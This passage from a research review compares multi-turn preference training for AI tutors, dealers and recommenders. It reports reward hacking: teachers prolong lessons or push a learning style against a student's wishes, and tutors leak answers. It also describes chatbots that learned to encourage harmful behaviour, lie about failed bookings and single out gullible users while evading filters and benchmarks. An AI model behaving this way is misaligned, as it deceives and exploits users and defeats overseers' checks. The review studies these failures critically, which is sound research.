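For the full comparison, Lang and colleagues used Flan-T5 XL as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes less compute to run than Gemini Ultra and, they report, correlates with it. They trained each tutor three times with different random seeds and compared every run of one method with every run of the other. The evaluation used 1,600 conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each tutor won.

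| Tutor | Against SFT | Against single-turn RLHF (predicted) | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF, predicted | 83.6 | – | 39.9 |
| Single-turn RLHF, played out | 80.3 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, predicted | 65.3 | 37.2 | 32.8 |
| Single-turn Nash-MD, played out | 67.6 | 34.6 | 45.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 60.1 | – |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 | 58.8 |

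Each of the three multi-turn tutors beat all four single-turn tutors. The played-out labels were no better than the predicted ones, even though the judge had seen how the lessons ended. Lang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the played-out labels reflect how a reply works out under the tutor's old policy, so they go out of date as the tutor changes. Second, both kinds of label compare only replies from the same point in a lesson, so they don't capture how that lesson compares with lessons that took a different path.

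Nash-MD did worse than RLHF on turn-level labels, so a preference model is not better in every setting. Lang and colleagues think the turn-level models were inaccurate and that Nash-MD followed them further from the reference policy than RLHF did.

Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 60.1% of comparisons but won less often against SFT than single-turn RLHF did. If each tutor had a single strength score, as in the usual formula for reward models, the results against SFT would imply that multi-turn RLHF wins only about 42% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF. Some of this discrepancy may be noise, since multi-turn RLHF's results varied a lot between training runs.

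Lang and colleagues then used Gemini Ultra, which had supplied the training preferences, to compare the strongest candidates. It judged 1,000 conversations per comparison, for tutors of two sizes. "Single-turn RLHF" here means the version with predicted labels.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF beats SFT | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF beats SFT | 83.6% | 89.9% |
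| Multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats SFT | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO-τ beats single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ beats multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The 95.1% may be slightly off. The original table also lists the reverse comparison, at 6.9%, and the two figures should add up to 100%.)

In the smaller model, feedback on whole lessons made little difference by itself, as multi-turn RLHF won only 54.8% of its comparisons with single-turn RLHF. That lead over an even split is larger than the margin of about three percentage points expected from chance in 1,000 comparisons. But when Flan-T5 XL judged the same two methods, the results had a standard deviation of six points across training runs, so a new run could easily remove that lead. Most of MTPO-τ's advantage at this size seems to come from the preference model and self-play.

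Whole-lesson feedback matters much more in the larger model, and the 82.0% is the strongest evidence for Lang and colleagues' hypothesis. It is less clear why size makes such a difference. They used the same two sizes of T5 for the student, reward and preference models, so the larger setup may differ in more than the tutor.

It is also unclear whether MTPO wins because it can handle circular preferences, which was the motivation for it. Preferences among the tutors are not circular, since with either judge each tutor beats every tutor ranked below it. Gemini Ultra's choices between individual lessons could still be circular, but Lang and colleagues do not report how often they are.

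### Selling cars

Lang and colleagues also trained a simulated car dealer to negotiate with a simulated customer. The reward was the sale price, which a language model extracted from the finished conversation. To test preference learning, they trained the dealer without access to the price, using only labels for which of two conversations was better. The conversation with the higher price was more likely to be labeled better, with the probability given by the same formula assumed in reward modeling.

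| Source of feedback | Method | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to prices | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Direct access to preferences | MTPO | 57.1 |
| Reward model learned from preferences | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 |
| Preference model learned from preferences | MTPO | 58.6 |

These figures are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 or ±0.3. With direct access, MTPO did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, though it had less information. Lang and colleagues call the two equally good, which is roughly right.

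The other two rows are more surprising because the preferences came from prices, so a reward model could in principle have reproduced them exactly, yet MTPO reached prices about 10% higher. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalize better to conversations unlike those in its training data. If so, this could also explain part of MTPO's lead on Education Dialogue.

The car dealer experiment is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment of what makes a good conversation. But it includes no single-turn tutor or dealer for comparison, so it supports MTPO without testing the claim that feedback on whole conversations is better.

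### Weighing the win rates

Wins over the SFT tutor are the least informative. Many of the lessons it imitates have an impatient teacher, so another tutor could often win just by being patient.

The comparisons between the trained tutors are fairer, but Gemini Ultra both labelled the training data and graded the resulting lessons. Using the same model for both fits Lang and colleagues' aim of optimising for Gemini Ultra's preferences, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would find the lessons better.

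With Flan-T5 XL as the judge, MTPO-τ beat single-turn RLHF in 64.6% of comparisons and multi-turn RLHF in 58.8%. It won by larger margins at both model sizes when Gemini Ultra was the judge. Flan-T5 XL may be a noisier judge, which would pull every result towards 50%. The tutors may also have learned to satisfy preferences peculiar to Gemini Ultra. Ratings by teachers, or by a strong model from another family, would help to distinguish these explanations.

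The multi-turn tutors may also have had an advantage because their training used the same question as the final comparison, namely which of two finished lessons is better. The single-turn tutors with predicted labels were trained on a different question. The played-out labels partly control for this because they use the judge's normal instructions. Tutors trained on those labels still lost to every multi-turn tutor, though only Flan-T5 XL judged those comparisons.

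Training on whole conversations also does not stop a tutor from exploiting flaws in its judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling model that was trained in full conversations with a simulated user and still exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as in single-turn training, for example by asking several questions at once. The reward averaged scores for single replies, so this is not direct evidence about feedback on finished conversations. But the judge in Education Dialogue also favours questions and participation, and a high win rate would not show whether a tutor had learned to ask too many questions.

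### Tasks where whole-conversation feedback did less well

Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested their MPO algorithm on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn tasks for chatbots. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in two ways that differed only in when a preference model compared the conversations. Comparing them right after each reply raised the average score from 6.22 to 6.63 out of 10, while comparing them at the end raised it to 6.46.

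Their explanation is that adjacent questions in these conversations often have little to do with each other. When the topic changes, later answers add noise to any judgement of the earlier one. In their experiments on maths problems, where the steps build towards one answer, the two signals did about equally well. A lesson is probably closer to the maths case, since the student's later replies depend on what the tutor said before. MT-Bench-101 supplies the user's questions, so an answer cannot steer the conversation and there is less to gain from planning ahead.

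Feedback on separate turns did better overall on MT-Bench-101, but end-of-conversation feedback did better on 4 of the 13 task types, including correcting earlier mistakes and asking questions that keep the user engaged. The overall score was an average of ratings for each turn, which suits a model trained on separate turns. Lang and colleagues graded finished lessons, which suits a model trained with end-of-conversation feedback, and that model did better in their experiment.

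Recommending books, games and businesses is closer to tutoring, because the system has to find out what a user wants. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, trained a recommender against simulated users and compared three kinds of training:

- Methods that learn from whole conversations, including imitation of good ones, brought only limited gains.
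- Methods that try several replies at a turn and play out the rest of the conversation made the recommender worse. The researchers blame noise from the simulated user.
- Their own method, ECPO, did best. A simulated user rates each reply and explains what was wrong with it, another language model rewrites the poor replies, and DPO trains the recommender to prefer the rewritten versions.

The failure of the played-out replies fits what Lang and colleagues found with their played-out labels. A general weakness of this approach seems to be that a single reply has a small effect on the outcome compared with everything that follows.

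ECPO's success is limited evidence for turn-level feedback, because ECPO also used a rewriting model, which the competing methods lacked. That model supplies better replies than the recommender might have found by itself. ECPO also mainly improved the manner of the conversation. The recommender's win rate against a GPT-based recommender rose from 48% before ECPO to 57% after it for books, and from 47% to 63% for businesses, but its share of successful recommendations rose by only two points and one point, respectively. The win rate measured flexibility, coherence and guidance, the same qualities that the simulated user rated in training. Still, human annotators also preferred ECPO's conversations to those of the GPT-based recommender, so the improvement was visible to people as well as to a language model.

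*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) reports more encouraging results for multi-turn training. The system's recommendations improved steadily over the conversation, which shows that it used what users told it. However, this result is not a comparison of feedback on individual turns with feedback on whole conversations.

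Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct comparison in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They trained models to negotiate in six simulated settings, such as selling goods and agreeing on a job offer. Their method, IterPO, combines the two kinds of feedback. It collects finished conversations, trains a Q-function to predict the eventual outcome from each reply, and uses its predictions as the reward in single-turn GRPO. After each round, it collects new conversations with the improved model and trains the Q-function again.

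| Method | Selling goods | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Short-sighted GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Multi-turn PPO | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Multi-turn KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

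The scores combine the quality of the deal with how quickly the model reached it, and higher is better. KTO learns from examples marked as good or bad, in this case by whether the negotiation ended in agreement. Short-sighted GRPO treats each turn as a separate problem and ignores later rewards.

IterPO scored highest in five of the six settings, which supports the idea that models benefit from learning about the long-term effects of their replies. But GRPO, which ignores those effects, beat multi-turn PPO in all six settings and multi-turn KTO in three. A training method that accounts for the whole conversation can therefore do worse than one that doesn't, if it is poor at identifying which replies mattered.

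IterPO's Q-function resembles the played-out labels in Education Dialogue, since both judge a reply by how the conversation ends. But IterPO keeps updating its estimates as the model changes, which addresses one reason Lang and colleagues give for why their labels failed. Jiang and colleagues also point out that collecting preferences between long conversations is often impractical, and IterPO needs only a recorded outcome for each conversation. However, they did not compare IterPO with MTPO, and a negotiation has a clear result that a lesson in Education Dialogue lacks.

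## Rewarding the teacher for finding out how the student likes to learn

In the original Education Dialogue experiments, the judge's instructions did not include what the student wanted, so a teacher could win by holding the same lively discussion with every student. Wan, Wu and colleagues try to fix this in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. Their method, CURIO, keeps the simulated student and the reward model, but after every student reply it also rewards the teacher for making the student's preference easier to identify. This extra reward is "intrinsic", meaning it is given for information the teacher should find useful, while the ordinary "extrinsic" reward is given for a good lesson.

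### A student with a hidden type

Each student in this version prefers either stories or hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this preference the student's type, u. The teacher cannot see the type, which stays fixed for the whole lesson and affects both how the student replies and how good a given lesson is for that student.

This is the partially observable decision process from the start of the report, with everything hidden about the student reduced to one label, the student's type. The uncertainty is then easy to write as a belief b_t, which gives the probability of each type after t turns. With two types, one number is enough, since a probability of 0.9 for stories leaves 0.1 for hands-on activities.

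The belief comes from a separate language model, the user model, a classifier that reads the conversation so far and outputs a probability for each type. Training involves four models: the teacher, a fixed student, a reward model that scores the finished lesson, and the user model, which produces a new belief after each exchange.

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary multi-turn RLHF works badly when the user's type is hidden. First, credit assignment is hard because the only score comes at the end. Second, some types of user are more common in the training data than others. A policy that suits the majority already earns a decent reward, and small changes to it may lower the reward before the policy gets better at serving everyone else.

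### Paying for a better guess

Let u* be the student's true type, which the experimenters know because they assigned it. The classifier's accuracy after t turns is b_t(u*), the probability it gives to the right answer. Three of the rewards that Wan and colleagues tried use this number:

- Change in accuracy: b_{t+1}(u*) − b_t(u*)
- Change in log accuracy: log b_{t+1}(u*) − log b_t(u*)
- Accuracy at every turn: b_{t+1}(u*)

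Suppose that a student likes stories, and that the classifier's belief in stories rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 and then stays there. (These numbers are invented.)

| Turn | Belief in stories | Change in accuracy | Change in log accuracy | Accuracy at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
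| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total after 2 turns | | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Total after 4 turns | | 0.40 | 0.59 | 3.4 |

The changes in accuracy always add up to the accuracy of the last belief minus that of the first, regardless of the number of turns, so turns 3 and 4 add nothing. Under the third reward, the same two turns more than double the total. Subtracting a constant such as 0.5 from the reward for each turn would not fix this, because every extra turn would still add 0.4. A teacher with the third reward gets the most by prolonging the lesson after it has found out what the student likes. This happened in training, where conversations grew longer as the teacher collected the reward.

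Wan and colleagues also appeal to a theorem about "potential-based reward shaping", which states that adding a reward equal to the change in some value over each step leaves the best policy unchanged. They hypothesize that such rewards make the best policy easier to learn. Strictly, the theorem holds only if the value drops to zero when the conversation ends, so that the teacher loses whatever extra reward it has gained. If the teacher keeps the 0.4, it has a small incentive to end the lesson with a student who is easy to classify, though it gains nothing by taking longer.

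Small changes to the formula can undo this protection. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also rewards increases in the belief in the right answer, but sets the reward to zero when the belief falls, to avoid penalizing the agent for a temporary loss of confidence. A belief that went from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again would then receive a total reward of 0.8, twice as much as a belief that rose once and stayed. An agent could therefore gain reward by confusing matters and clearing them up again. The method also includes an efficiency term, which should reduce the incentive to do this.

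A time limit is a simpler safeguard. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), a health coach earns a curiosity bonus when its estimates of the user's health literacy and confidence become more certain. The bonus has full weight only in the first few turns (two in the study's simulator) and then fades to zero, so prolonging the conversation earns almost no extra bonus.

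### Does the extra reward produce better lessons?

The clearest gains came on a different task, whose whole aim was personalization. Wan and colleagues had a model act as a health advisor that talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. The model gets the extrinsic reward only if the strategy is the right one for the user's profile. The SFT model succeeded 54% of the time, multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%.

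The RLHF advisor did worse with users it had not met in training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorized links between superficial details of the training users and the right strategies, whereas the CURIO advisor had learned to ask questions that tell users apart. This seems likely, since the extra reward encourages such questions. The 87.5% is the best result among several versions, so it may overstate the method's performance a little, but this can't explain much of the 19-point gap.

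Education Dialogue is a harder case because a lesson can fit the student's preference and still be bad. Wan and colleagues therefore had Gemini compare pairs of lessons separately on personalization (how well the teacher tailored the lesson to the student's true preference) and quality (whether the conversation was coherent and good overall).

The win rates against multi-turn RLHF differ between versions of the paper. The table shows the win rates from the July 2025 revision beside those from another version.

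| Added reward | Personalization, July 2025 | Quality, July 2025 | Personalization, other version | Quality, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 57.28% | 28.16% | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Change in log accuracy | 75.95% | 54.43% | 74% | 57.5% |

In both versions, each reward made the lessons more personal, but only the logarithmic one did so without making them worse. The size of the effects is much less certain. The July percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 316 comparisons, and the others to whole numbers out of 400. With samples of that size, chance could easily move a result by five points. The logarithmic reward's lead on quality is therefore small enough to be chance in July (54.43%) but not in the other version (57.5%). Chance cannot explain why the change-in-accuracy reward won 57% on personalization in one version and 75% in the other, so something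 about the training or the evaluation must have changed.

The teacher rewarded for accuracy at every turn had the most lopsided result. In July, it won 92.09% of the comparisons on personalization but only 12.66% of those on quality. On personalization alone, it would have ranked first by a wide margin.

It is less obvious why the change-in-accuracy teacher also lost on quality, since it had no reason to prolong the lesson. It may have acted more certain of the student's preference than its evidence justified. Suppose the teacher has enough evidence to be right 60% of the time when it guesses that the student prefers stories. If the classifier's belief in stories also rises to 0.6, the average change in accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.02. If the teacher instead fills the lesson with stories until the belief reaches 0.95, the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.09, although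 the teacher knows no more than before. The logarithmic reward discourages this, averaging +0.02 in the first case and −0.54 in the second, because a confident mistake lowers the reward far more than a confident success raises it. This explanation would fit the pattern in the table, but it is a conjecture from the formulas, and it assumes that the teacher keeps its total reward when the lesson ends.

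The judge's personalization score measures whether the lesson suited the student's stated preferences. The evidence on learning styles is weak, so a higher score would not show that a real student had learned more.

### The teacher that insisted on hands-on work

Wan and colleagues also tried rewards based on entropy, which do not use the student's true type. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is highest when the classifier assigns both types equal probability and zero when it assigns all the probability to one. Rewarding the teacher for reducing entropy seems reasonable because a good question should make the classifier's prediction more certain.

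The resulting teachers did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one lesson, the student said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The teacher was earning its reward by getting the classifier to label the student a hands-on learner, regardless of what the student had asked for.

Suppose half of the students like stories and half like hands-on work. The teacher pushes hands-on activities on all of them, so firmly that the classifier's confidence that the student is a hands-on learner rises from 50% to 95% every time.

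| Reward | Student who likes hands-on work | Student who likes stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Change in accuracy | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Change in log accuracy | +0.64 | −2.30 | −0.83 |

If the teacher had asked each student what they liked and the classifier had become 95% sure of the right answer, the fall in entropy would also have been 0.49. A teacher that finds out what students like can therefore earn the same entropy reward as one that ignores them. Insisting may even be the safer policy, since it does not depend on the student giving a clear answer.

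The entropy reward would be harmless if the classifier were perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predictions made with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time. The average fall in entropy would then equal the average change in log accuracy. But the classifier reads the teacher's lines as well as the student's, so the teacher can raise the classifier's confidence without supplying any evidence about the student. Training rewards the teacher for finding ways to do this.

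The ordinary reward at the end of the lesson can cause a similar failure. The reward model in this environment isn't given the student's type, and the teacher trained by multi-turn RLHF alone settled on a style it called a "role-playing video". This style mixes elements of different preferences and didn't match any student's preference, but it still earned high scores.

Wan and colleagues address this with the accuracy-based rewards, which reduce a teacher's reward for a lesson if it misleads the classifier about the student. They report that this resolves the problem. As the table shows, the plain version only removes the average gain from insisting, while the logarithmic version penalizes it.

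Even an accurate classifier doesn't guarantee a well-adapted lesson. If the student mentions a love of stories in the first turn, the teacher has already received most of the available reward and could go on to lecture. This is probably prevented by the same weakness that the controlling teacher exploited, which is that the classifier also reads the teacher's lines. Teaching through stories therefore makes the classifier more confident that the student likes them. The personalization may come as much from this side effect as from curiosity. A test would be to give the classifier only the student's lines and check whether the teacher still adapts.

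The remedy also requires knowing each student's true type, though only during training. A simulation supplies the type, but a developer who trains on conversations with real people doesn't have it. The health-coaching study estimates each user's type from survey answers and the dialogue, and its bonus rewards the agent for reducing the entropy of that estimate. The agent could exploit this bonus in the same way if it were larger or lasted longer.

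### Chatbots that learned to work on the user

The controlling teacher misled a classifier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reward comes from the user instead. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then used KTO to train the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The experiment used 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

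| Setting | Opening situations | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | 2 | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the risks |
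| A user asks a political question | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The original chatbot behaved well except in some conversations about trying something harmful. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

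In these first experiments, every simulated user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people who ask for help with a personal problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in the first setting with a mixture of users. Most had a background that described them as independent, and they rated the chatbot sensibly. The rest came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the second group's backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

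This complicates the case for curiosity rewards. The chatbot had, in a sense, personalized its replies very well, and Williams and colleagues point out that it could not have earned the maximum reward any other way. A bonus for identifying the user's type would have rewarded the chatbot for telling gullible users from independent ones, which is the first step in exploiting them. Whether knowledge about a user helps or harms that user depends on the main reward, which in this experiment was the user's approval.

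Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the bad behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and began to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder for a filter to catch, because each remark could be innocent.

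Standard tests also did little to reveal the problem. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the chatbot that had targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all. The chatbots trained with extra safety data scored better on such tests but didn't behave much better in the conversations that mattered.

No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users easy to exploit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of what training does when such users exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to be exploitable, which the 2% result supports. Their setup also differs from Education Dialogue, where the student does not score the lesson. A closer parallel would be a tutoring company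 that trained its tutor on pupils' ratings, since some pupils might give top marks to a tutor that does their homework.

The conversations were also much shorter than a lesson. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour increased little compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method working poorly over long conversations, and expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

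## Training a maths tutor against a student whose answers can be checked

In most of the experiments so far, a judge, a classifier or a user rated the conversation, and models sometimes learned to get high ratings without helping anyone. Maths allows a stricter measure, because a program can compare the student's final answer with the correct one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues base their tutor's reward on this comparison. The reward is higher when the student can solve the problem after the lesson, with a deduction if the tutor gave the solution away.

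### The lesson and the test

The problems come from BigMath, a large collection of multi-step maths problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept those with a single numerical answer that the student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gets right between 1% and 60% of the time. They used 10,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. Without help, the student solves about 25% of them. The tutor starts out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solves about 66%. The tutor doesn't receive the solutions, so it may be unable to solve about a third of the problems it teaches.

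Each lesson begins, at random, with either the student's attempt or the tutor asking for one. It ends when the tutor closes it or after 16 turns, counting both speakers. The student is a model prompted to act like a student and to cooperate, because there will be a test at the end. It has no scripted misconceptions, so its mistakes are the model's own.

After the lesson, the student writes eight full solutions and a program checks the answers. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also reads the conversation with two sets of instructions. Under the first, it checks whether the tutor revealed the answer or did key steps without involving the student. Under the second, it assesses helpfulness and style, and rejects tutors that write long messages, dominate the conversation or switch languages. The judge applies each set twice, and a single rejection fails the lesson.

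The tutor trained with GRPO on eight conversations per problem. A run used only about a fifth of the training problems, which produced roughly 16,000 conversations, and took two days on four A100 graphics processors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put the cost at about $400.

### A penalty for giving the answer away

The main part of the reward is

reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if the judge rejected the lesson, otherwise 0).

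The penalty λ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose that in one lesson the tutor tells the student the solution, and the student then gets all eight answers right. In another lesson on the same problem the tutor only gives hints, and the student gets five right. (These lessons are invented.)

| Lesson | Share correct | Judge | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor gives the solution | 1.000 | Rejects | 1.000 | 0.250 |
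| Tutor gives hints | 0.625 | Accepts | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Without a penalty, giving the solution is the better policy. Hints become better once λ exceeds 0.375, the difference between the two shares.

Raising λ further above that point may matter less than expected, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of eight lessons. If four lessons were like the first and four like the second, the hinting lessons would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether λ was 0.75 or 1.5. In real groups, however, the share of correct answers also varies among the accepted lessons. A larger λ reduces the effect of that variation on the advantages, so the tutor learns less about which hints work.

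The penalty also has no effect when the judge rejects all eight lessons, because every reward falls by the same amount and the advantages don't change. The tutor then learns which way of giving the answer works best. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected lesson scores −λ however well the student does. If the judge rejects all eight lessons in this version, they all get the same score, and the tutor learns nothing about either goal.

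### Solve rate against leakage

For the test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, a model from another family, to judge whether the tutor had leaked the solution. The gain is the student's solve rate after the lesson minus its solve rate before.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Lessons with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
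| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| SFT | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor with no penalty is a clear case of reward hacking. It is prompted never to reveal the answer, but training tripled how often it does. In one printed example, it solves the whole problem in its first message. The student's solve rate rises by 36.2 points to about 61%, just below the 66% that the untrained tutor model achieves alone. This is roughly what one would expect if the student were mostly copying.

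Raising the penalty from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 cuts leakage by 64 points and lowers the solve rate by only about five points. After that, less leakage generally comes with fewer solved problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as tracing a Pareto frontier, the set of tutors that no other tutor beats on both measures.

The pattern isn't smooth, however. The tutor with λ = 1.0 leaks more than the one with λ = 0.75 (18.4% against 10.6%) and helps the student slightly less, so it is not on the frontier. Random selection of the 500 test problems would rarely produce such a wide gap. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, since reinforcement learning on whole conversations is noisy and each λ has only one result. The broad trade-off is well supported, but these results are not precise enough for a developer to choose between λ values 0.25 apart.

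The SFT tutor imitates about 14,000 examples from lessons that the judge accepted, and the DPO tutor learns from 36,000 pairs of better and worse lessons. The untrained tutor gave all of these lessons. Both trained tutors leak more than the untrained one, which is surprising for SFT. Perhaps the training judge accepted some leaks that Gemma later detected. For DPO, the better lesson in a pair is the one with the higher combined reward, so it may have ranked higher because of correct answers alone. The results also fit Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' concern about training on an older tutor's conversations.

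LearnLM almost never leaks answers, but its student barely improves. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it gives too little help. They also trained a tutor only for the judge's approval, with no reward for correct answers, and it performed similarly, with a gain of 7.6 points and 3.4% leakage. The reward for correct answers therefore seems to be what makes the other trained tutors useful to the student.

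### Leakage depends on the judge

How much a low leakage rate shows depends on what the judge counts as a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses the square root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor asks the student to work out 9², then says, wrongly, that the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away, asks the question again, and praises the student for replying "81".

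This tutor mistakenly presents a wrong answer as correct. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reaches 6,561 on the same problem, but its conversation appears as a bad example because the tutor does all the work. Neither set of instructions tells the judge to check whether the tutor's maths is correct. The program would give the first lesson no credit for an answer of 81, but that lesson would still score higher than one in which the tutor leaked a wrong solution and the judge noticed.

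Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also found that tutors with a low penalty reduced problems to fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave the student nothing to think about. The measured leak rate depends heavily on whether this counts as a leak. Macina and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, later tested the untrained Qwen model and TutorRL-7B, the tutor from the earlier project, with the same student. These are the two weak tutors that gave the answer in 93% and 83% of dialogues. In the original test, the untrained model had leaked in only 29.3%. The later test also forbids the tutor to make the remaining work trivial, and it uses a much stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

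The problems and lesson lengths also differ between the two tests, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. The trained tutor leaks less than the untrained one in both tests. But a figure such as 10.6% depends on one judge's reading of one set of instructions, and a teacher might find a different rate.

The leakage rate may also be low because the simulated student cooperates with the tutor. Adak and colleagues distinguish passive leakage, where the tutor volunteers the answer, from adversarial leakage, where the learner presses for it. These tests cover only passive leakage. A student who wants to finish the homework quickly would be a harder test.

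### Checks outside the training environment

MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark for maths tutors, includes four tasks in which a learned reward model compares the tutor's reply with a human teacher's. The λ = 1.25 tutor won between 57% and 72% of these comparisons, depending on the task, while the untrained model won between 37% and 60%. The tutor with no penalty did only slightly better than the untrained model, so the gains seem to come from the penalty. The SFT model had the highest win rate on the easier of the two scaffolding tasks, 64%, and was also better at locating and correcting students' mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that a good tutor may need both kinds of training.

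They also checked whether learning to withhold answers had made the tutor worse at maths. The scores below are percentages on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 77.9 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 77.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 |
| SFT | 79.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
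| Multi-turn DPO | 78.0 | 87.0 | 76.4 |

Reinforcement learning did much less damage than SFT, and DPO did none, but the table includes only the hard version. On MathTutorBench's problem-solving task, the λ = 0.75 tutor's accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, close to SFT's 77%. The method therefore preserves reasoning better in some versions than in others.

### What the solve rate measures

The solve rate measures whether the conversation contains enough for this particular model to finish this particular problem. It does not measure learning, because the student is a fixed model that the lesson cannot change. The final test prompt contains the whole conversation, followed by a request for a complete solution, so if the tutor wrote down the method, the student can read it and apply it.

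That is still useful, because a program checks the answers and the tutor cannot earn this part of the reward by sounding like a good teacher. An explanation that confuses the student tends to score badly, even if a judge would admire it. Some real tutoring also has the same aim, such as helping a pupil who is stuck on tonight's homework.

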